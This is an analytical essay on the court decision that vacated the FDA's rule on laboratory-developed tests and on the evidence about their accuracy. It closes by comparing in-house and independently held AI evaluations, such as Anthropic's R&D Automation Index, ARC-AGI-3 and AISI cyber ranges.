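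A provision of the device law that received less attention exempts licensed practitioners from registering with the FDA if they make devices solely for use in their own practice. AMP wanted the exemption to cover laboratories connected with such a practitioner. The FDA replied that it covers only individuals who personally meet its conditions, which is the more literal reading. The exemption is also a problem for the laboratories' wider theory, because it shows that Congress expected some professionals to make devices in the course of their work. The College of American Pathologists, a professional body, disagreed with AMP here. In a brief that the FDA cited, it explained that developing and using test systems is not in itself the practice of medicine.

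### The radiologist and the surgeon

Jordan compared laboratory testing to other medical work. A radiologist who reads an X-ray depends on a device, the X-ray machine, but provides a service that the FDA does not regulate. A surgeon who repairs a heart valve uses instruments and sutures, but that does not make the operation a device. If combining tools to produce a medical result counted as manufacturing, he reasoned, the FDA would have authority over nearly every medical examination or procedure.

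The FDA replied that the comparison overlooks the difference between regulating a device's design and regulating how well someone uses it. A skilled doctor cannot perform a safe procedure with a badly designed device, and even the most proficient laboratory cannot get a meaningful diagnosis from a test whose design lacks clinical validity.

The radiologist resembles a laboratory that runs an authorized kit, because she did not build the X-ray machine and the FDA has regulated the company that did. The surgeon is closer to a laboratory that develops its own tests, especially a surgeon who devises a new operation with standard instruments. The FDA would not review that operation, however risky it was, and an LDT built entirely from legally marketed components is in some ways similar.

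Unlike a surgeon, who can adapt an operation to the patient and change course halfway through, a laboratory fixes its reagents, its procedure and the cutoff between positive and negative in advance. It then applies them to every sample, perhaps thousands of times, for patients its staff never meet. An error in the design affects all of those patients in the same way, as a manufacturing defect would. Jordan's comparison is most persuasive for a test that a hospital's pathologists perform and interpret case by case, and least persuasive for a proprietary test that a company runs in large volumes for the whole country, but his ruling covers both.

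### Would the FDA's reading make CLIA pointless?

Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, its first laboratory law in 1967, the Medical Device Amendments in 1976 and CLIA in 1988. Jordan took this sequence as evidence that Congress regarded device safety and the accuracy of laboratory testing as separate problems. He noted that a House report on the 1988 law described existing laboratory regulation without mentioning the device law, and that the report said CLIA would create a "unified regulatory mechanism". He concluded that CLIA would have been largely or entirely pointless if the FDA already had power over laboratories' tests in 1988 and was merely choosing not to use it.

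The FDA replied that CLIA governs how well a laboratory performs tests, while device law governs how a test is designed and whether its results are clinically valid. It gave the example of a laboratory that satisfies CLIA by accurately measuring a blood protein that is supposed to indicate Alzheimer's disease, even though the protein has no meaningful connection with the disease. The agency also cited *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz*, a unanimous 2024 Supreme Court decision under which courts presume that two statutes on the same topic can operate together unless someone shows a real conflict.

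This was the FDA's strongest reply, and Jordan's claim that CLIA would be pointless goes too far. CLIA sets rules for staff, daily controls, proficiency testing and inspections in every certified laboratory, including the many that run only authorized kits. These rules would be useful even if the FDA reviewed every LDT. However, the FDA's division between performance and design is not perfectly clean, because a laboratory that establishes the accuracy and detection limit of its own test under CLIA is checking the test's design as well as its staff's skill. The two laws would therefore have overlapped on analytical validity.

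Jordan's more modest argument is harder to dismiss. If Congress had believed the FDA already had authority over in-house tests, it would probably have mentioned that authority when writing a new law on laboratory quality. Silence is still weak evidence, and the FDA could cite two statutes in response. CLIA itself relaxes its requirements for laboratories that perform only simple tests, including tests the FDA has approved for home use. A Medicare payment law has a special category for tests offered only by the laboratory that developed them, and FDA clearance or approval is one way for a test to qualify.

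The home-use provision proves little, because home-use tests are ordinarily kits. The Medicare provision is harder for the laboratories to explain, because it is hard to see how the FDA could clear a laboratory's own test if no such test could ever be a device. The agency had reviewed and authorized some tests from laboratories that applied.

### Loper Bright and the FDA's record

In June 2024, less than two months after the FDA published the rule, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine called Chevron deference. Since *Loper Bright*, judges must determine the statute's single best meaning themselves. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) emphasizes that Judge Jordan relied on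 *Loper Bright*.

It is debatable whether this change affected the outcome. Both sides insisted that the device definition was unambiguous, and Jordan agreed with the laboratories that its plain text settled the matter, so he could have ruled the same way under the old doctrine. The change would have mattered more if he had found "apparatus" unclear, because the old doctrine would have required him to accept any reasonable reading by the FDA.

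*Loper Bright* still allows courts to learn from an agency's early and consistent interpretation. The FDA said it had held its interpretation since 1973, but Jordan counted only from 1992. The health department's policy changes in 2020 and 2021 also weakened the FDA's claim of consistency. The FDA dismissed the department lawyers' 2020 memorandum as one official's opinion that nobody had authorized for public release. But a judge did not have to give much weight to an interpretation that the FDA's own parent department had once doubted.

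Jordan also objected that if LDTs were devices, tens of thousands of laboratory professionals had been openly breaking the law for nearly fifty years, protected only by the FDA's choice not to enforce it. Violations of the device law can be crimes, some punishable by prison. He thought it implausible that Congress had intended this. The objection is strong as a matter of fairness, and the FDA had invited it by repeating that unreviewed tests remained illegal even under its exceptions. It is much weaker as evidence of what "device" meant in 1976, because the laboratories' exposure grew out of decades of non-enforcement that Congress could not have foreseen.

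### Setting the rule aside for everyone

After finding the rule unlawful, Jordan had to choose a remedy. The FDA had argued against universal vacatur, which sets a rule aside for everyone, not only those who sued. It called this a recent invention that the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how agencies make rules, does not require. In its second brief, the FDA asked to argue further about the remedy once it knew the court's decision.

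Jordan vacated the rule, cancelling it nationwide. That is the normal remedy for an unlawful rule under decisions of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in Texas. Papagiannopoulos notes that Jordan also thought it impractical to limit relief to the plaintiffs, because the associations' members were so numerous and varied. He refused to send the rule back to the FDA while leaving it in force. Courts sometimes do that when an agency might repair its reasoning, but a better explanation could not give the FDA authority that Congress had withheld.

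Vacating the rule nationwide was sound under the law that applied in Texas. There was also a strong practical reason to do it, since a narrower order could have left two hospitals in the same city under different rules because only one belonged to a plaintiff association. Judges disagree more widely about whether the Administrative Procedure Act authorizes nationwide vacatur, and a district court in the Fifth Circuit could not settle that dispute.

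Jordan's *Final Judgment* (2025), the two-page order that accompanied the opinion, vacated the entire rule and sent the matter back to the Secretary of Health and Human Services for further consideration. The order removed the rule throughout the country, but a district court's interpretation of a statute does not bind other courts. If the FDA brought a case against a laboratory in another state, a judge there could interpret the definition of a device differently.

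### What the court did not decide

The laboratories also claimed that the rule was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision made without adequate reasons. ACLA argued that the FDA had not adequately considered laboratories that had relied on its past practice of not enforcing its requirements. AMP disputed the quality of the evidence that LDTs endanger patients. Jordan did not rule on this claim, because a rule that exceeds an agency's authority is invalid regardless of the reasons for it.

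He decided that Congress had given supervision of laboratory services to CMS. He therefore made no finding on whether LDTs are accurate enough, or whether a laboratory's validation of its own test is an adequate safeguard. His decision also doesn't settle whether outside review of LDTs would be worth the money.

Jordan also declined to apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great political or economic significance. He thought the statute's plain text was enough to decide the case, though he wrote that the concern behind the doctrine was relevant. The FDA had argued that the rule was far too small for the doctrine to apply. The rule would cost private parties an average of about $1.17 billion a year, whereas recent cases under the doctrine had involved sums such as $430 billion in forgiven loans.

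Another gap may matter more in practice. Jordan defined the services he was discussing as tests that professionals develop, validate and perform within "a single clinical laboratory". He did not explain that limit, as Papagiannopoulos observes, or discuss what happens when more than one organization develops the test. A company that designs a test at a research site in one state and runs it at its certified laboratory in another cannot be sure that Jordan's reasoning protects it. However, the order set aside the whole rule, including the parts on such tests.

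### Rescission, and what remains with the FDA

The government's lawyers wrote their briefs in the last months of the Biden administration, but by the time of the ruling a new administration had taken over, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, was among the defendants. The FDA announced on its website that it would not appeal. The rule's first stage, due in May 2025, never began. In September 2025 the agency formally rescinded the rule, removing the ten words from section 809.3 and restoring the earlier definition. Papagiannopoulos considers this consistent with the administration's general reluctance to regulate. Because nobody appealed, no higher court has examined Jordan's reasoning.

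The ruling does not affect the FDA's authority over kits. Jordan used a COVID-19 test kit as an example of a packaged product, as opposed to a laboratory's service. The FDA can also regulate the instruments and reagents that companies sell to laboratories, since the statute names both. It therefore keeps some indirect influence over LDTs, much as it had after its 1997 rule on reagents.

The FDA can also regulate collection devices. If a company posts customers a plastic tube to fill with saliva and return to its laboratory, the FDA can review whether the tube keeps the sample stable in the post, because the tube is a physical article that the company distributes to the public. On Jordan's reasoning, the FDA cannot review how well the laboratory's test of that saliva works. The same reasoning casts doubt on the FDA's authority over laboratory-made tests that its policy of not enforcing its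 rules had never covered, such as those sold directly to consumers, although Jordan's definition assumes that a doctor orders the test for a patient.

Software is harder to classify. Jordan wrote that devices are tangible, and software is not tangible in any ordinary sense. But the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes certain software functions from its definition of a device, which would be unnecessary if no software could be a device. The FDA therefore has a good argument that it may still regulate diagnostic software that isn't excluded, at least when a company sells it to laboratories as a product. A program that a laboratory writes to interpret its own results and never sells looks more like part of the laboratory's service.

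## Are in-house tests less accurate than reviewed kits?

Nobody has established how accurate LDTs are in general, and Judge Jordan did not have to decide the question. For a few common cancer mutations, laboratories' own tests have performed about as well as FDA-approved ones. Nearly half of the laboratories tested on less common mutations made five or more errors. Most LDTs have never been compared in either way, in some cases because no kit exists to compare them with.

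Both sides nevertheless sound confident. The experts in *LDTs in Flux* (2026) argue that LDTs already meet strong standards. The FDA concluded in its 2024 rule that LDTs lacked appropriate assurances of safety and effectiveness.

### Three cancer genes

In *Comparison of laboratory-developed tests and FDA-approved assays*, Kim, Bartley and colleagues (2018) compared LDTs with FDA-approved companion diagnostics, which are tests doctors use to check whether a particular drug suits a patient. They used 6,897 answers from the College of American Pathologists' proficiency testing for cancer genes. Of these, 2,524 were on BRAF (from 14 samples), 2,216 were on EGFR (from 11 samples), and the rest were on KRAS. They found both kinds of test highly accurate and judged their performance equivalent.

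Moncur and colleagues (2019) later sorted the same answers by method in *Performance comparison of different analytic methods*. They found that 23 of 26 commercial kits were more than 95 percent accurate. The FDA had probably not approved all 26. LDTs for which the laboratory named no kit were at least 96.8 percent accurate (1,123 acceptable answers out of 1,160).

French researchers also found good results from in-house methods. For *Performance and Cost Efficiency of KRAS Mutation Testing for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*, they sent 120 DNA samples to 40 laboratories and collected 5,448 results. The laboratories used different methods, some developed in-house, but their agreement scored above 0.8 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the 1,128 results from preserved tumour tissue was a false positive.

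In a letter to CMS, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) still relies on Kim's study and also cites Merker and colleagues (2019), who found very high agreement between laboratories that use newer sequencing methods to read many stretches of tumour DNA at once. That finding is reassuring, but it does not show how the laboratories compare with anyone using an approved kit.

Kim's study has a similar problem, because many of the approved kits were no longer in their approved form. According to G2 Intelligence's *LDTs, FDA-Approved Companion Diagnostics Perform Similarly* (2018), more than 60 percent of laboratories reported modifying a kit's intended use. Like the hospital that ran a tissue kit on plasma, those laboratories were performing LDTs. So the study largely compared tests that laboratories had built with tests they had adapted from approved products. It is good evidence that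 laboratories can do either competently, but weaker evidence of how a kit performs when a laboratory follows the label. The College's samples also may not have tested the changes each laboratory made.

### The SPOT/Dx pilot

The FDA's best evidence comes from the SPOT/Dx (Sustainable Predictive Oncology Therapeutics and Diagnostics) pilot project. The project concerned panitumumab, a drug for advanced bowel cancer that does not work if the tumour has certain mutations in the genes KRAS or NRAS. An approved companion diagnostic, the Praxis Extended RAS Panel, tests for those mutations, and the organizers wanted to know whether LDTs could match it.

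*Reference Samples to Compare Next-Generation Sequencing Test Performance for Oncology Therapeutics and Diagnostics* (Pfeifer and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of sample. For the first, the organizers edited known mutations into human cells and preserved the cells in paraffin, as hospitals preserve tumour tissue, so laboratories had to carry out the whole test. For the second, they inserted mutations into computer files of sequencing data, which tested only the laboratories' software. The samples covered 36 variants, each present in 5 or 15 percent of the DNA copies.

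Nineteen laboratories analysed both kinds. Seven reported every variant correctly, three made fewer than five errors, and nine made five or more. Most of the errors were missed mutations. In a real patient, a missed mutation could lead to treatment with a drug that cannot help instead of a better one.

*Diagnostic Quality Assurance Pilot* (Allen, Aronson and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper by members and observers of the steering committee, reports that laboratories had most trouble with changes to two or three neighbouring letters of DNA, and with variants close to the smallest amount their tests could detect. Some laboratories also made errors on the computer files, which involved no chemistry, so the organizers suspected outdated software.

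The FDA called the pilot "one of the only true head-to-head comparisons" of LDTs with an authorized test, and noted that the LDTs were less accurate. When critics pointed to a reanalysis of the data, the agency replied that the new analysis raised the number of perfect scores only from seven to eight.

The pilot's organizers compared results from 19 clinical laboratories with Illumina's validated performance specifications for its approved kit, Praxis. None of the 19 ran the kit, which was not on sale in the United States until they had finished, so the pilot was not a head-to-head comparison and does not show how they would have performed with Praxis. Illumina and three expert laboratories did test the samples during an earlier phase, but the purpose was to check that the samples worked.

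Other kits have the same gap. Alger (2021) interviewed Jochen Lennerz, a laboratory director at Massachusetts General Hospital, for *Blueprint for regulating lab-developed diagnostic tests*. Lennerz pointed out that manufacturers submit data from their own in-house testing. He said that their products' routine performance in hospital laboratories "remains a question mark".

### Was the pilot too hard?

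At a December 2020 meeting about the results, some pathologists complained that the pilot had been "intended to force labs to failure". They argued that the variants were unusual and that many laboratories do not report mutations at such low levels. One insurer's representative asked how much it mattered if doctors had seen some of these variants in five patients or fewer.

Allen and colleagues also record the replies. Nobody had called the pilot too difficult until the results came in. The organizers had taken the variants from the approved kit's list, and they counted a miss as an error only if the variant was above the detection limit the laboratory claimed. One participant cited studies in which, for many mutations that guide treatment, 10 to 15 percent of patients' samples had the mutation in only 5 to 10 percent of DNA copies.

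The reply about detection limits is the convincing one. A laboratory may reasonably decide not to report faint mutations, but if it claims to detect them at 5 percent, it is fair to test that claim. The objection about rarity is a good argument against a different conclusion, that nearly half of real patients at these laboratories would get a wrong answer. The pilot cannot support that conclusion because its samples contained disproportionately many difficult variants.

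The comparison had other limits. The organizers used no patient tissue and did not collect the reports that laboratories would have sent to doctors, which might have contained warnings. Amgen, which sells panitumumab, and Illumina had proposed the kit for the comparison, so both had an interest in the outcome, although the College of American Pathologists ran the testing. The participants were volunteers already enrolled in the College's proficiency programme for cancer sequencing. Laboratories that volunteer are likely to be better than average, which would make LDTs look more accurate than they are.

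In its paper on the pilot, the steering committee reported that about two-thirds of the laboratories performed about as well as the approved kit, while the FDA wrote that almost half of the tests were significantly less accurate. Most of the committee's discussions took place before the final paper appeared, which may explain part of the difference.

### How 97 percent becomes a quarter

The same results can also produce opposing headlines, depending on whether someone counts correct answers or laboratories that made errors. Suppose that every laboratory gives the right answer 97 percent of the time, and that an error on one sample doesn't make an error on the next more likely. The chance that a laboratory gets all ten samples right is 0.97^10, or about 0.74, so about 26 in every 100 laboratories will make at least one error. A supporter of LDTs can accurately report that they are 97 percent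 accurate, while a critic can accurately report that about a quarter of laboratories got something wrong.

In *The Italian external quality assessment for RAS testing in colorectal carcinoma*, the organizers sent ten tumour specimens to 88 centres. The error rate was 3 percent with one common sequencing method and 1.3 percent with another, but 23 centres (26 percent) reported at least one false positive or false negative.

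The longer a test is, the less likely even an accurate laboratory is to get everything right. If each laboratory in the SPOT/Dx pilot was tested on 36 variants, one that was right 97 percent of the time had a 33 percent chance of a perfect score. Nineteen such laboratories would produce about six perfect scores, and the pilot had seven. In its rulemaking, the FDA cited the fact that only seven laboratories got everything right, but that result alone is not a sign of poor accuracy.

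Chance alone does not explain why nine laboratories made five or more errors. At 97 percent accuracy, fewer than one laboratory in 200 would make that many mistakes in 36 answers. Even if every variant came up twice, chance would produce only one or two such laboratories among 19. Some laboratories were therefore much worse than 97 percent on these variants, and their errors were not independent. A program that mishandles one change to neighbouring letters will probably mishandle others.

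An average can hide this kind of clustering. Imagine that 85 laboratories in 100 never make a mistake and the other 15 are right only 80 percent of the time. The overall accuracy is again 97 percent. On a ten-sample test, about 13 laboratories would make an error instead of 26, so the critic's headline would look milder. But patients whose samples went to one of the 15 weak laboratories would be worse off, because one in five of their results would be wrong.

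### The early COVID-19 tests

The FDA rarely saw the evidence behind an LDT before 2020, because few laboratories applied for review. Many applied at once during the pandemic. According to the FDA's 2023 proposed rule, 82 of the first 125 requests from laboratories for tests that detect the virus's genetic material had problems with design or validation. Several laboratories were already using their tests but sent no validation data. One laboratory had validated its test so badly that the measured performance changed 400-fold when the validation was repeated properly, and the laboratory took the test off the market.

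A laboratory can also mislead itself without being dishonest. An academic medical centre tried its test on 12 known positive samples, and the test detected all of them. The FDA asked for more, so the centre ran another 12. Over both batches the test detected only 17 of 24, or 71 percent, which means it missed seven of the second 12. The first 12 samples were too few to show how accurate the test was, because a test that detects only 78 percent of positive samples will still detect 12 out of 12 about one time in 20. Those samples may also have been unusually easy.

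These findings are more worrying than the proficiency results in one respect, because two-thirds of applicants had trouble validating a technique that laboratories had used for decades. The technique was the polymerase chain reaction, which copies genetic material until there is enough to detect, and newer methods might cause more trouble. However, these were the first requests in an emergency, from laboratories that had to work fast, and many were unfamiliar with what the FDA expected. A validation problem is also a fault in the evidence for a test, and the test itself may still be sound. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021), the FDA helped many of the laboratories correct the problems.

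The 82 requests cannot show that laboratories did worse than kit makers without the same figure for manufacturers. The health department's inspector general did not limit its criticism to laboratories. HHS OIG (2022) found that the FDA had received a record number of requests for COVID-19 tests, which were often low quality, and that some problematic tests reached the market. The first test the FDA authorized, from the government's own Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was unusable in many public health laboratories for weeks. GAO, Congress's auditor, counted more than 18,000 reports of performance problems with COVID-19 tests by the end of 2021, but that total includes both authorized and unauthorized tests.

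The FDA had laboratories and manufacturers run their tests on the same set of reference samples to find the smallest amount of virus each test could detect. Alger reports that most tests, from laboratories and companies alike, were less sensitive than their makers had first claimed. The exercise cost a laboratory between $1,800 and $7,800. The result suggests that anyone who measures their own test is inclined to overrate it, and that shared reference samples can correct this quite cheaply.

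### Twenty case studies

In 2015 the FDA published a report on 20 LDTs that it considered inaccurate, unsafe, ineffective or of poor quality, and that had harmed or might have harmed patients. Its 2023 proposal added examples. In one, a false positive on a genetic test for a heart-rhythm disorder led doctors to implant a defibrillator in a healthy person, who then received inappropriate shocks.

Cases like this show that a wrong result can do serious harm, and they can show how this happens, but not how often. The FDA picked the 20 tests from tens of thousands of LDTs because something had gone wrong with them, and it had no way of finding failures nobody had noticed. It acknowledged that it had not confirmed every complaint it cited, and that the published studies did not mean every laboratory was making bad tests.

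Some of the examples do not bear on the comparison with kits. The agency mentioned an LDT for early cancer detection that gave nine false positives for every true diagnosis. A fairly good test can produce that ratio when the disease is rare. Suppose 50 people in 10,000 have cancer, and a test detects 40 of them and wrongly flags 3.6 percent of the healthy people. It will produce about 360 false alarms, or nine for each cancer it finds. A kit with the same error rates would do the same. An FDA reviewer could ask whether the benefit of screening justified so many false alarms. That would be a real advantage of review, but the question is more about how the test is used than how accurate it is.

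Reviewed kits fail too, as one of the FDA's own examples shows. High doses of biotin, a vitamin that people take as a supplement, interfered with certain tests that use antibodies to measure a substance in blood. Premarket review had missed the flaw. The FDA noticed it after the tests were on the market, by combining reports from several manufacturers, and the makers redesigned a number of tests. The FDA could not say whether any LDTs had the same flaw, because it had no list of them. The public record is also lopsided, because manufacturers must report serious malfunctions to the FDA, while the failures of LDTs tend to surface through lawsuits, newspapers and complaints.

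Theranos is the best-known failure of in-house testing. The company claimed it could run many tests on a few drops of blood, and it performed them in its own laboratories. CMS inspectors found serious deficiencies at its California laboratory in 2015, and CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate the following year. FDA inspectors objected to the tiny tube in which Theranos collected blood, which they classed as an uncleared device. Each agency acted under its own law, but by then the company had already reported results to a great many patients. Because this is a single case, and the company also misled people about its technology, it is weak evidence of how accurate an honest hospital's LDTs are.

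### What proficiency testing cannot show

Proficiency testing checks analytical validity but not clinical validity, so laboratories can agree perfectly on a measurement that predicts nothing about disease. The FDA cited a 2016 study in which several patients of African American descent received false positives on genetic tests for an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. A laboratory can make such an error even when it reads the DNA correctly, if it lists a harmless variant as a cause of the disease. Fifty laboratories that rely on the same list would all make the error, and they would all pass a proficiency test that only required them to identify the variant in the sample.

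AMP now accepts part of this point. In a letter to CMS, it asks for the CLIA rules to require laboratories to establish the clinical validity of every LDT they offer, which it says laboratory professionals already do. But AMP would accept evidence ranging from clinical trials down to case histories, so its proposal would not necessarily give doctors the assurance that a kit's clinical data provide.

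A laboratory may also miss something because it did not test for it. In *RAS testing in metastatic colorectal cancer*, Dutch researchers had a reference laboratory retest tumour samples from 17 pathology centres. Where both laboratories had run the same test, they agreed on all 163 samples for the RAS genes and all 144 for BRAF. That 100 percent agreement does not cover ten mutations that the reference laboratory found and the centres had not tested for. In four of the ten cases, the centre tested BRAF only if a doctor asked.

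Proficiency samples are also easier to work with than many real ones. *BRAF-V600E testing in metastatic colorectal cancer and new, chemotherapy-free therapy options* describes the BEACON drug trial, in which a central laboratory repeated tests that local hospitals had done. It clearly confirmed the local finding of a BRAF mutation in 90.7 percent of cases and clearly contradicted it in 1.6 percent. Most of the remaining cases involved specimens with too few tumour cells. A programme that sends out carefully prepared samples will miss this problem, which affects both kits and LDTs.

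### Where this leaves the comparison

The evidence does not show whether LDTs as a class are as accurate as reviewed kits. Kim's study and SPOT/Dx are more consistent with each other than the two camps suggest. Laboratories that take part in proficiency testing do very well on common mutations in much-studied genes, whichever kind of test they use. On uncommon mutations at low levels, some of them do badly and others make no mistakes. Differences between laboratories therefore seem to matter more than the average difference between LDTs and kits, at least in cancer genetics, where most of these studies took place.

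Neither side's sample represents LDTs as a whole. Kim's method works only where an approved kit exists and enough laboratories enrol in a common programme, so it leaves out tests for rare diseases, where laboratories say LDTs are most needed. The FDA's collection includes only LDTs that failed. A better study would send the same unlabelled patient samples to laboratories that run a kit exactly as approved and to laboratories that run their own tests, then follow the patients to see whether the results predicted their outcomes.

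Until someone does that, the strongest argument for outside review may be less about average accuracy than about what doctors can learn about a test's performance. Anyone can look up an approved companion diagnostic's performance figures on the FDA's website. Individual laboratories' proficiency results are generally not public, and the organizers of SPOT/Dx agreed to keep participants' names secret, even from their own steering committee, because they feared few laboratories would take part otherwise. An oncologist who reads that nine laboratories made five or more errors cannot tell whether her own hospital's laboratory was one of them.

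## Which AI evaluations resemble in-house tests, and which resemble kits?

No agency sorts AI evaluations into kits and in-house tests, so the sorting has to start from who controls each part of an evaluation. Five questions cover most of it:

- **Who designed it?** The designer chooses the tasks and decides what counts as success.
- **Who holds the tasks?** A developer that has the questions can tune its model to them, deliberately or by accident.
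- **Who runs it?** Whoever runs an evaluation picks the harness, the settings and the number of attempts, and sees the runs that went badly.
- **Who established its error rates?** Someone has to find out how often the scoring is wrong and how much the score varies between runs.
- **Can anyone else run it unchanged?** If so, a second team can repeat the work and catch mistakes.

For an LDT, the answer to the first four questions is the laboratory, and the answer to the fifth is no. For a kit, the manufacturer designs the test and establishes its error rates, and any suitably certified laboratory can run it according to its label. The third question hardly distinguishes LDTs from kits in medicine, because a laboratory runs both. It matters more in AI, where a developer that runs an evaluation is usually testing its own product.

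One organisation may design an AI evaluation and another may run it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from control of the resources it needs, such as computing power, data, funding and access to models. In a 2025 joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who controlled only the design were at most partly independent. They also found that some institutes in the joint exercises ran tests others had designed, roughly as a hospital does with a kit.

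### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of that work, up from less than 1 percent in February.

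The word "leads" comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a research organization, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, or "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put more than 90 percent of its work at AL3 or above and none at AL5, which leaves at least 64 percent at AL3. The headline figure therefore depends on where the judge draws the line between close direction and supervision.

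According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages. It grouped them under 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then studied how staff had carried out the tasks and how much AI had contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, had proposed a similar approach, in which companies could sort their internal records of AI use into standard categories and so report them in a common vocabulary.

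An outsider can examine the scale and the method, but cannot re-rate the tasks without Anthropic's records. That matters because even a fairly good judge can distort a share like this one. If Claude led 22 percent of the work, and the judge recognized all of it but wrongly rated 5 percent of the remaining tasks as Claude-led, the index would be about 26 percent (22 percent plus 5 percent of the other 78). If the same procedure produced the February figure, the judge can have made this mistake on at most 1 percent of that month's tasks, so a constant bias cannot explain most of the rise. The judge could still have made the mistake more often by August if more of the tasks were borderline.

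Any index of this kind also has to weight its tasks. Suppose a company has ten kinds of task, and an AI leads three that together take up a tenth of the staff's time. The AI leads 30 percent of the work if every kind of task counts equally, but 10 percent if they are weighted by staff time.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic would like other developers to publish comparable figures. But if each company sampled its own tasks and used its own model as the judge, two companies might both report 26 percent and mean quite different things, like two hospitals that each built their own test for the same protein and chose their own cutoffs.

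Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures such as these. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already had extensive access to related evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This differs from the share of work Claude leads, because an AI could lead a quarter of the tasks and save little time if people spent as long checking them as they would have spent doing them. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

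There is still a good case for in-house measurement here because, as with a test for a rare disease, the practical alternative may be no measurement at all. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks of what a model can do may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They propose other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital, but companies hold much of the data these would need. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases.

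### The speed-up task and the "research intern"

In June 2026, Anthropic had made a similar argument in *When AI builds itself*. It wrote that public benchmarks show a great deal about what AI systems can do but cannot show how much they are speeding up AI development, so evidence of that has to come from inside the companies. One piece of Anthropic's evidence is a task in which Claude receives code that trains an AI model and tries to make the code run faster. The score is the old running time divided by the new one, so cutting the time from 60 minutes to 15 is a fourfold speed-up.

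This leaves much less to judgment than the index does, because most of the scoring is timing, and someone only has to confirm that the faster code still trains the model properly. But the ratio depends on how slow the original code was. A program that finishes in 10 minutes is six times as fast as one that took 60, but only twice as fast as one that took 20. Reproducing the result requires the same starting code, hardware and limit on Claude's time. Comparisons between successive Claude models are more dependable than the ratio if Anthropic keeps the set-up fixed.

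The task also has a gap like the one between analytical and clinical validity, because an accurately measured speed-up may not predict how much faster Anthropic's research will go. If researchers spend most of their week waiting for computing time or debating which experiment to run, faster training code will speed up their research by less than the measured ratio.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade news site, reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

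Those interventions are consistent with the milestone, since its definition allows for human direction. But an intern who needs an occasional hint is different from one whose supervisor has to rescue every second project. OpenAI decides which of these meets its definition, just as a laboratory director decides whether an LDT's sensitivity is good enough. An outsider can check whether the published figures fit the definition, but not whether the tasks were typical or how much help counted as an intervention.

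### Evaluations that outside bodies hold

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The games come without instructions, and the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize publishes some of the games and keeps a "Semi-Private" set, on which it runs and scores the models itself.

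The score reflects how few actions a model needs, compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. It works somewhat like the reference interval for a blood test, which helps interpret a result by comparing it with those of healthy people. ARC Prize states that humans can solve every game, while OpenAI estimates from the gameplay records that the average tester would score only 48 percent on the public set. Both can be right, because a game is solvable if some people finish it, even if the average player misses some levels and wastes moves on others. A model's score should therefore not be compared with 100 percent as if that were the average human score.

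The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a person or an AI can practise an attack without harming anyone. One range imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to capture completely. Another imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. AISI built the ranges, keeps them, runs the models on them and counts the steps each model completes. The scoring is fairly objective because a model has either taken over a machine or it hasn't. The result still depends on how much computing AISI allows per attempt, because a stuck model can often make progress if it can keep trying.

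AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to requests involving hazards such as violent crime or self-harm. MLCommons, an industry consortium that includes technology companies, publishes a set of practice prompts and keeps the official ones secret. It has a group of AI models judge whether each of a chatbot's answers is a violation, then turns the share of violations into a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent", largely by comparison with reference models. Like Anthropic, MLCommons relies on AI judges, but it applies the same judges to every company's chatbot. An error in the judging is therefore less likely to favour one company, although it may still favour a particular style of answer.

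| Evaluation | Designer | Who holds the tasks | Who runs it | Who established the error rates | Can others run it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D Automation Index | Anthropic, using Epoch AI's scale | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Claude as judge | Anthropic | No, the records are internal |
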